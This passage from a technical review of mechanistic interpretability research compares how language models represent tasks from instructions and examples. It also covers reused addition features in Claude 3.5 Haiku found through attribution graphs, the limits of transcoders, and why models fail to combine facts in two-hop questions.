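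*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that, in 12 models, performance on prompts with a few examples depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only when extracted at certain colon tokens and that, in Gemma 3 models, they failed to induce tasks without examples.

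### Vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended the method to instructions. They gave Llama-3.1-405B examples of each task and asked it to write instructions for a much smaller model. For antonyms, these included "Reverse the semantic meaning" and "Create an opposing term". They kept the five instructions that worked best for each task and averaged each head's output over prompts containing them.

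An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they used three other kinds of uninformative prompt: strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. As before, they scored each head by how much its average output raised the probability of the correct answer. They then added up the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. In the best models, this raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

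The heads found using instructions were mostly different from those found using examples. The two lists of 20 heads had seven in common in each of two Llama-3.2-3B models, and four in each of two Llama-3.1-8B models. Four is more than chance, since two random lists of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Better performance with one kind of prompt can't explain the difference, at least in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where instructions and ten examples both give about 85% accuracy.

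*Causal Head Gating* (2025) provides more direct evidence of separate routes by switching off selected heads. It fitted the selection on five tasks to disable one kind of prompt while preserving the other, then tested it on a sixth. When the aim was to disable instructions, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. When the aim was to disable examples, it fell to 0% with examples and to 21% with instructions. The second result is much less clean because the heads removed to disable examples were evidently important for instructions too.

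### Adding and mixing the two vectors

Davidson and colleagues also inserted both vectors at once. This gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in three of the four models, which they take as a sign that the vectors carry complementary information. But adding two vectors also changes the stream more than adding one. When they added the same vector twice as a control, some models did about as well as with the two different vectors.

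If the two vectors were equivalent and equally strong, adding both should have the same effect as adding either one twice. The control is therefore more informative than the main result, and its mixed outcome leaves open whether the vectors are equivalent. The difference was clearer when the best layer was chosen for each insertion.

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) avoids part of this problem by averaging vectors instead of adding them. The experiment used Idefics2, a model that processes both images and text, and took whole activations instead of the outputs of selected heads. Averaging the instruction vector with the example vector reduced the number of examples needed for good performance. An average can't be longer than the longer of the two vectors, so greater length doesn't explain the gain. The paper suggests that the instruction defines the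 task generally while the examples clarify the format of the answer. If so, the two vectors would be compatible but not interchangeable.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues chose heads using one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and built vectors from those heads' average outputs on the other kind. These mixed vectors did worse than vectors that used the same kind of prompt for both steps, though instruction heads with outputs from examples usually did better than the reverse. The researchers conclude that instructions use heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, whereas the heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

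The reported scores for individual heads support this asymmetry only in absolute terms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction heads score 0.0037 on example prompts, and the example heads score 0.0019 on instruction prompts. But top heads generally score higher on example prompts. The example heads score 0.0147 on their own prompts, and the instruction heads score 0.0067 on theirs. The instruction heads thus reach 25% of the example heads' score on example prompts, while the example heads reach 28% of the instruction heads' score on instruction prompts. In the other three Llama models in this comparison, the example heads have the clearly higher percentage. The asymmetry may therefore reflect stronger signals from examples rather than a more general role for the instruction heads.

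### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used a different method to look for a shared signal. They applied the unembedding matrix to each head's output and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of these tokens is on a prepared list of words describing the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. It counts as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

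In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the top tokens of head 22 in layer 13 include "opposite" and "reverse" both on "The antonym of push is" and on "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:", which never mentions antonyms. When Yang and colleagues considered only prompts that the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads.

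Some of these heads also serve several tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 gives words for "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and words for "companies" when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. It resembles the heads in the previous section that carry whichever fact the model has to read.

The 73% is good evidence that the two styles use many of the same heads, since the heads whose outputs match task words could have been different in each style. It is weaker evidence that those heads write the same signal in both. A head is on both lists only if its output matches the same vocabulary in both styles, so the definition guarantees some similarity. The threshold is also low, because a head can qualify even if its output fails to match on nine prompts out of ten. And as the reconstructed antonym vector showed, even 100 matching words don't guarantee the same effect.

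Some heads whose outputs identify the task can't pass that information to later heads either. In the paper's examples for translation into Spanish, head 7 in layer 31 gives "Spanish" for both styles. Layer 31 is the last of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, which are counted from zero. The head's output can therefore affect the final MLP and the logits, but no later attention head can use it to find the translation.

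### Patching both sources into the same prompt

To test the effect of these signals, Yang and colleagues used prompts that don't specify a task, such as "Japan:". They replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with the heads' average outputs on prompts with instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", or with examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They multiplied these averages by a range of factors and measured how often the model answered with the correct capital, such as "Tokyo" for Japan.

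Averages from the two styles raised accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, Yang and colleagues used the same heads' averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. These didn't have the same effect, so the signal contains more than a general instruction to recall a fact about a country. These results are the best evidence so far that instructions and examples lead to similar task signals. Activating the heads recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks most of the relevant information must travel by another route.

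The heads that read this signal are probably what Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, whose top tokens include the answer instead of a description of the task. When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads' outputs, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. This supports composability, because strengthening one part had the expected effect on the next. But the connection may be indirect, since other components could lie between the two groups.

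### Why one wording works better than another

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same set of antonyms can vary fourfold depending on the prompt. Yang and colleagues propose that this happens because some prompts activate the shared heads too weakly. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and these heads wrote larger outputs on average. Adding examples to the prompt had a similar effect. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active lexical task heads.

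The correlation alone isn't strong evidence, because anything that grows with the number of examples would tend to correlate with accuracy. But Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of lexical task heads on failed prompts with stronger average outputs from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers, so weak task signals cause some errors.

Examples can also fit a second task, which competes with the intended one. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should name the manufacturer, Dodge, but it answers "America". North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, and such ambiguous examples activate the heads for "country" more and those for "company" less. In another experiment, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. It scored 94% with clear examples and 0% when the even number in every example also came first. The 0% somewhat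 understates how well the model did, since choosing the first number fits those examples equally well.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Davidson and colleagues found little overlap and Yang and colleagues found a lot, including in one model that both studied, but the two groups counted different heads.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12, from the Llama and OLMo families | 13, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families |
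| Tasks | About 50 | 17 in the main comparison |
| How a head qualifies | It is among the 20 with the largest average effect on the answer | Its output contains a word for the task on at least 10% of prompts |
| Selection | Once for all tasks | Separately for each task |
| Heads shared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 of 20 | 73% on average |
| Main test | Add the heads' summed averages to the stream | Replace the heads' outputs with scaled averages |

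Averaging over tasks could easily exclude a head that matters for only one of them. Suppose a head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.1 in one task and has no effect in 49 others. Its average effect is 0.002, well below the 0.0067 of the top instruction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Conversely, a head with a large effect won't count as a lexical task head if its output doesn't resemble a word for the task. Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the heads they identified and the top 20 function-vector heads in this model.

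*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found a similar division using other criteria. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by prompt format, while vectors from another set of heads grouped by concept across formats. The results of Davidson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues are therefore compatible, since a model can have some heads that depend on how the prompt presents the task and others that depend mainly on the task itself. Davidson and colleagues allow for this, saying they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

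Neither study swapped the two signals at the interface and compared how the components that read them responded. Davidson and colleagues measured only accuracy after adding vectors. Yang and colleagues patched both signals into prompts that lacked a task, where a scaled-up average might be enough to induce the task even if the natural signals differ. In the retrieval heads, they tested the effect of signal strength, not whether the heads responded alike to signals from instructions and examples.

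An exchange could use two prompts, "The antonym of push is" and the three pairs followed by "push:". The experimenter would swap the lexical task heads' outputs at the last token between the prompts, without scaling them, and compare the retrieval heads' attention and outputs before and after. Outputs from a prompt asking for a synonym would serve as the control. Many of the same heads write the signal in both styles, so a successful exchange would mean that the earlier circuit that reads an instruction and the one that infers a rule can replace each other as sources of input to those heads.

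## Addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that serve many contexts

An attention head can carry many unrelated signals, so two tasks that share a head may use it for different signals. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers that trace circuits through a smaller unit, the feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation.

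### Attribution graphs

The method imitates the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are wide networks that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input with few units active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used them to trace circuits through MLPs because they imitate a step of computation, whereas a sparse dictionary only reconstructs activations. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

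To study one prompt, they hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation fixed. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, they add an error term to make up the difference. This replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and what each feature receives is now a simple sum:

input to feature t = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + …

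Here a₁ is the activation of an earlier feature and w₁ₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Error terms and input token embeddings add terms of the same kind. An attribution graph shows each term as an arrow. Short prompts can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This usually removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand and test the graph by changing those features' activations in Haiku itself.

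Each feature is a candidate interface between modular circuits. Earlier circuits affect later ones through a feature only by setting its activation, a single number that scales a fixed set of output vectors. Two different circuits that produce the same activation therefore supply identical signals through that feature. This is true by construction in the replacement model, but whether Haiku has an interface at the same place needs testing.

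### Two paths to 95

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. There are only 10,000 prompts of this form with two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation at the equals sign for all of them.

One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed into a lookup feature, written _6 + _9, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Later features combine the estimate and the last digit to give 95.

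The lookup step is necessary because of how features add their inputs. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second. It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

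The two paths supply complementary signals, so neither could replace the other. "Ends in 5" fits ten of the numbers below 100 and "near 92" fits several, but only 95 fits both well.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two paths were separate by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual activation. Suppressing either number's last-digit features weakened the rest of the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features had the reverse effect. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph is more reliable for predicting which path will change than for predicting the resulting number.

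The changed answers are also better evidence than the changed features. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their interventions fix the activations up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph.

Lookup features are more plausible candidates for supplying equivalent signals. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from both the _6 + _9 and _7 + _8 lookup features, so these two could supply the same last digit to the same downstream features in 36 + 59 and 37 + 58. This inference is based on the transcoder's weights, not on an experiment that swapped the two signals in Haiku.

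### Sums in other kinds of text

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that _6 + _9 is also active in texts that nobody wrote as sums.

| Text | Addition that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | 1959 + 36 = 1995 | Attribution graph and interventions |
| Table of astronomical measurements | Start at minute 6, duration about 39 minutes, end at minute 45 | Reading the example |
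| Table of rising costs | 26,880 + 8,970, which begins with 35 | Reading the example |

The citation is the best evidence of reuse. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year. Five features in the citation's graph also appear in the graphs for plain sums. The citation's graph also contains features for journals founded around 1960 and for founding years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the _6 + _9 lookup feature with the one for _9 + _9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who had studied these features only in plain sums could have predicted the new last digit, so the experiment supports composability as well as reuse.

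For the two tables, the evidence is that the feature is active and that a reader can find a suitable 6 and 9, which leaves room for error. The increase in the cost table is 8,970, which presumably gives a 9 only when rounded to thousands. Ameisen and colleagues also admit that they had mistaken a _6 + _9 feature for one that represents sums ending in 5 when they judged from text examples alone. In arithmetic they could check such a label against all 10,000 sums, but few other subjects allow such a complete check.

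The result of an addition can also be used in different ways. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the graph shows features for 4 + 5 promoting the answer "9" by default. Features that detect the type of expression also direct the result into a further step as an intermediate value. If the graph is right, the same addition feature feeds some later components that use 9 as the answer and others that use it in a multiplication. How the model detects that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add, remains largely unexplained.

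### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, early language-specific features lead to shared features for the concept "small" and for antonyms. These lead to shared features for "large", while a separate group of features represents the language and helps select the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

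The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in each prompt's own language.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language.
- They replaced the features that identify one language with those for another, and the answer changed language.

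These experiments come close to exchanging signals between circuits, because features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. But each replacement changed the signal's meaning, whereas a test of equivalence would replace the French signal for "small" with the English one and check that the components that read it behave as before. The synonym features also needed six times their natural activation, so this doesn't show that signals of ordinary strength are interchangeable. The shared "large" features also promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

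Languages share features for more than antonyms. Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations and found that the active features overlapped much more in the middle layers than in the first and last layers. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same pattern across layers in 12-layer models they trained on five languages. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, and the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output.

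The pattern also appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, so the shared features need not be English features reused for other languages. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern a property of the architecture, which is rather a strong claim because their four-layer models did not show it. Their score also measures only where a feature is active, and a feature active in two languages may still have different effects in each.

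### Grouping, errors and frozen attention

The diagrams in both Anthropic papers depend on researchers' judgment about which features belong together. Researchers have reason to group features, because when Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve, only narrower features for particular contexts. But if a group contains different features on different prompts, it can make two computations look more alike than they are.

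Lindsey and colleagues reply that they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. They add that narrow features can also hide a shared mechanism, in which case their evidence understates how much the model reuses mechanisms. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the need for judgment by grouping features automatically. As a control, it intervenes on random features outside the groups, using the same number of features in each layer.

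The error terms are harder to dismiss. Haiku's transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and because an error term has no incoming arrows, a path cannot be traced back beyond one. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the input tokens. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, a GPT-2 graph for the opposite of "large" scores 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the influence comes from errors. In some graphs, errors obscure almost everything. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are a favourable selection.

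Freezing attention also hides why a head attends where it does, even when a graph shows that the head carried information from one word to another. This matters for antonyms because the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where heads attend.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention. How much a head attends to a position depends on the match between a query and a key. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, this match splits into one term for every pair:

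(q₁ + q₂ + …)ᵀ W (k₁ + k₂ + …) = q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + …

Here q and k are features at the two positions and W is the head's query-key matrix. For the French prompt, Kamath and colleagues found a small set of heads that carry the change from "small" to "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku answer with synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". This fills the main gap in the original graph. However, to separate the heads' contributions, they replaced the transcoders with sparse dictionaries trained on the residual stream, so the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear.

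### Transcoders that learn a different circuit

A transcoder can also reproduce the MLPs' outputs without computing them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this risk and tested for it by making the same changes in the replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Olah (2025) demonstrated the problem in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* by training a transcoder on a network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that memorised that input, although the network treats it like any other.

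*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong from February 2026, argues that the cross-layer design makes this worse. Its example is a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised the four input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. A graph based on this transcoder would leave out the step that combines the XORs, though the real network fails without it.

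According to the post, the penalty that keeps few features active favours one early feature that writes to many layers over a chain of features that follows the real computation. The penalty grows with the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4.

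There are signs of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer and were also trained jointly, showed no such imbalance. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer version showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these features changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer version had no equivalent features and made the answer look purely memorised.

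The post concedes that nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so the per-layer version could be the misleading one. The toy network also has only 16 possible inputs, few enough to memorise. One commenter suggested that the licence example might just be a feature that this particular transcoder missed, and the reply was that the penalty encourages such omissions. Another commenter had tried a separate penalty for each layer's output vector, the fix that the post considers most promising, on a Qwen 3 model. It made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

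This objection doesn't cast doubt on the change from 1995 to 1998, because that change happened in Haiku, not in the replacement model. The order of the steps is less certain. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so replacing _6 + _9 can change the residual stream in several places, including places where Haiku would normally write the result of a later step. The experiment therefore doesn't locate a single interface where the lookup result passes to the components that read it.

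### Exchanging sums between numbers and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that addition is reused at a more definite location in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, without using transcoders. When asked questions such as "What is six months after August?", the model seems to treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14 and only then convert 14 to February.

For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that replacing the stream's component along them would change the answer in the expected way. This method changed the starting month with over 95% accuracy when applied before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, while directions for the answer worked almost perfectly. The MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs. The researchers identified 28 of its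 neurons, about 0.2%, that perform addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

They then swapped the signals for the sums between tasks. Inserting the signal from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", and such insertions worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. Insertions into questions about weekdays and hours also worked, with at least 40% accuracy. In the other direction, signals from month questions made the model complete plain sums with the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both correspond to September, so the signal carried the sum rather than the month.

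This is the exchange of natural signals that the GPT-2 and Othello experiments lacked. Feucht and colleagues trained the directions on each task separately, so they had not optimised for success across tasks. The signals came from the same 28 neurons, so the result is strong evidence of reuse and composability, but not of different circuits supplying equivalent signals. The circuits differ earlier, where the model gets an 8 from "August" in one prompt and from a numeral in the other. Exchanging signals after the addition can't establish whether those two inputs are interchangeable.

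## Multi-step questions: whether one circuit's output reaches the next

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model can compute that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Researchers call this a two-hop question, with Texas as the bridge entity. If a separate circuit handles each hop, the representation of Texas is the interface between the two circuits. A model may contain both circuits and still fail if the second cannot use the first one's output.

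### Replacing Texas with California

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

They checked the graph by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

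The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in the Dallas prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento".

This is good evidence for composability. The California features came from another prompt, and the circuit that recalls capitals answered "Sacramento", as the two hops predict. The shortcut wasn't strong enough to preserve "Austin". Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation to change the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit the circuit less naturally. The interface may therefore work better for states than for other places.

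This swap changed the signal's value, as the antonym swaps in Haiku did, so it doesn't test whether different circuits can supply an equivalent signal. A matched swap would take the Texas features from a prompt about another Texan city, such as Houston.

### Layers run in one direction

Within one forward pass, a single run through the layers, information can only move from earlier layers to later ones. A component in layer 20 of a language model therefore can't pass its result to layer 10, which has already run, just as Othello-GPT can't feed its finished board back into its early layers. Layer 10 can't pick up the result at a later token in the prompt either, because its heads read only what layers 0 to 9 wrote at earlier positions.

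Suppose a model stores the capital of Texas only in the MLP of layer 8 but doesn't work out that Dallas is in Texas until layer 12. It can answer a question about either fact alone, but it can't combine them to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may need a second copy of the capital in a later layer, unless it first writes out the word "Texas". That word then enters the first layer like any other token, and layer 8 can use it.

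### Sending results back to earlier layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested whether this constraint explains why models fail on two-hop questions. They built 82,020 questions from the Wikidata database, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model could still answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since it might be guessing. In six models from the Llama and Pythia families, they compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions where it knew both facts but failed to combine them.

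To see which entity an activation represents, they inserted it into a second prompt in place of a placeholder word. The placeholder follows short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, so the model should then describe the entity the activation represents. They found the bridge entity at the position of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly.

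On questions that the 32-layer Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token at layer 13.5. On failed questions, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. This delay suggests that the first hop sometimes finishes too late. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions than on correct ones.

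They then tried what they call back-patching. They recorded an activation at a later layer, reran the same prompt and put that activation into an earlier layer at the same position. The layers in between could then process it in a second pass.

| Model | Failed questions corrected by patching at "Imagine" | Failed questions corrected by patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
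| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

(The column headings use the example question. The first position is the last token of the first hop.)

These figures are generous because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Back-patching also preserved all the answers that were already correct, but this means little because only one pair had to leave each answer correct. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance.

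In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as we would expect if the lower layers hold facts that the upper ones lack.

Running out of layers can't fully explain these failures, though. On the questions that the 80-layer Llama 3 70B failed, the bridge entity appeared at layer 29.2 on average, which left about 50 layers for the second hop. Either those layers lacked the necessary fact or they couldn't use the bridge entity in the form they received it.

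### A form that later layers can use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this problem by training small transformers on 40,000 invented facts. Each fact connects one entity to another through a relation, as "performer" connects "Imagine" to John Lennon. An eight-layer model learned every fact individually, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them. The researchers then gave it new two-hop questions, some of which needed the other 5%.

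| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in two-hop questions | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Learned only on its own | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Learned only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
| Learned only on its own | Learned only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could therefore use an unpractised fact for the first hop but not for the second. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way when different facts lead to it. At layer 5, they replaced the bridge entity's activation with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the model usually failed after this swap. Later it succeeded more often, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time. Random noise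 in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was using the activation.

This comes close to the matched exchange needed to test equivalent supply, because both signals occur naturally and represent the same entity. However, the researchers checked only the final answer, and they used noise as a control when another entity's activation would have been better. The signals also come from different facts, but the same circuit may produce both, since the same early layers may retrieve them in the same way.

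The second hop fails for a different reason. When a fact appears on its own, the early layers find the answer, so the later layers only have to convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map from layer 5 could predict the last layer's activation almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. They conclude that the later layers never learn to look up an unpractised fact from an intermediate activation.

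The looped model runs the same four layers twice, so every fact available for the first hop is also available for the second. This works only if the bridge entity's activation resembles that of an ordinary input by the end of the first pass. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's activation at layer 5 and the same entity's activation at layer 1 was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model. On natural-language questions about Wikidata facts, a looped model reached 79% accuracy when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were.

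### Answers without a middle step

A model can also answer a two-hop question without detectably representing the bridge entity. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) examines this in a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer and looking for the intermediate result.

When the task was to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish answer. But the model could correctly give the birth year of a film's director without the director appearing. In 82% of examples, there was either a strong trace of the intermediate result or almost none.

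The model tended to skip the middle step on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a good approximation of the answer's unembedding vector. In these tasks, there may be no interface between the two hops for an experimenter to patch. Failing to decode an intermediate result doesn't prove that it's absent, because it could be in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't reveal, but a second decoding method gave similar results.

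Larger models fail less often, but they still fail. When Llama 3 models knew both steps of a question, they failed to combine them 72% of the time at one billion parameters and 39% of the time at 405 billion. o4-mini, which reasons in text before answering, failed on 18% of such questions, while GPT-4o, which doesn't, failed on 49%. This difference fits the layer-order constraint, although the two models may differ in other ways that matter.

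In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Biran and colleagues' decoding method on questions with up to four hops. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2, earlier than the first bridge entity, which appeared at the subject at layer 5.6.

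Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many likely entities at once and that later attention layers choose among them. Their result is evidence against a strict sequence of hops, but it doesn't show that the early answer comes from a completed chain. They included only questions that the model answered correctly, and when a small model gets a four-hop question right, the answer may often be easy to guess.

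### Whether longer questions use more layers

If a model does work through the hops one by one, questions with more hops should make more use of late layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tests this, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

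effect of skipping layer s on layer l = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

Here c is what layer l normally adds, c′ is what it adds after the skip, and the double bars denote a vector's length. They used ten school maths problems and kept the largest effect for each pair of layers. Skipping layers in the second half had much less effect on later layers than skipping those in the first half, although both halves mattered for the output. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, most layers in the second half had hardly any effect. The late layers seem mainly to refine the prediction of the next token, without producing results that other layers use.

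To compare questions with different numbers of hops, Csordás and his colleagues calculated a depth score from each layer's effect e on later tokens:

depth score = (1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + 3 × e₃ + …) / (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …)

If the effects in a four-layer model are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 30/10 = 3. The score did not increase with the number of hops in a question or with the difficulty of a maths problem, though the comparison used only 20 examples at each level.

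In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the activation at one token with an average, at each layer in turn, to see how long the model needed that token. In an arithmetic example with several steps, the model needed all the numbers until about the middle layers. A model that worked step by step should have needed the numbers for later steps for longer. They describe the results for a two-hop question as less clear.

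These findings are stronger evidence against long chains than against a single join. Biran and colleagues found that both hops in Llama 3 70B usually happen in the first half of the model. On correctly answered questions, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 27.1 on average, and the answer at layer 30.7. A model can therefore join two facts without using its late layers. In addition, the depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it may miss a second hop that affects only the next word.

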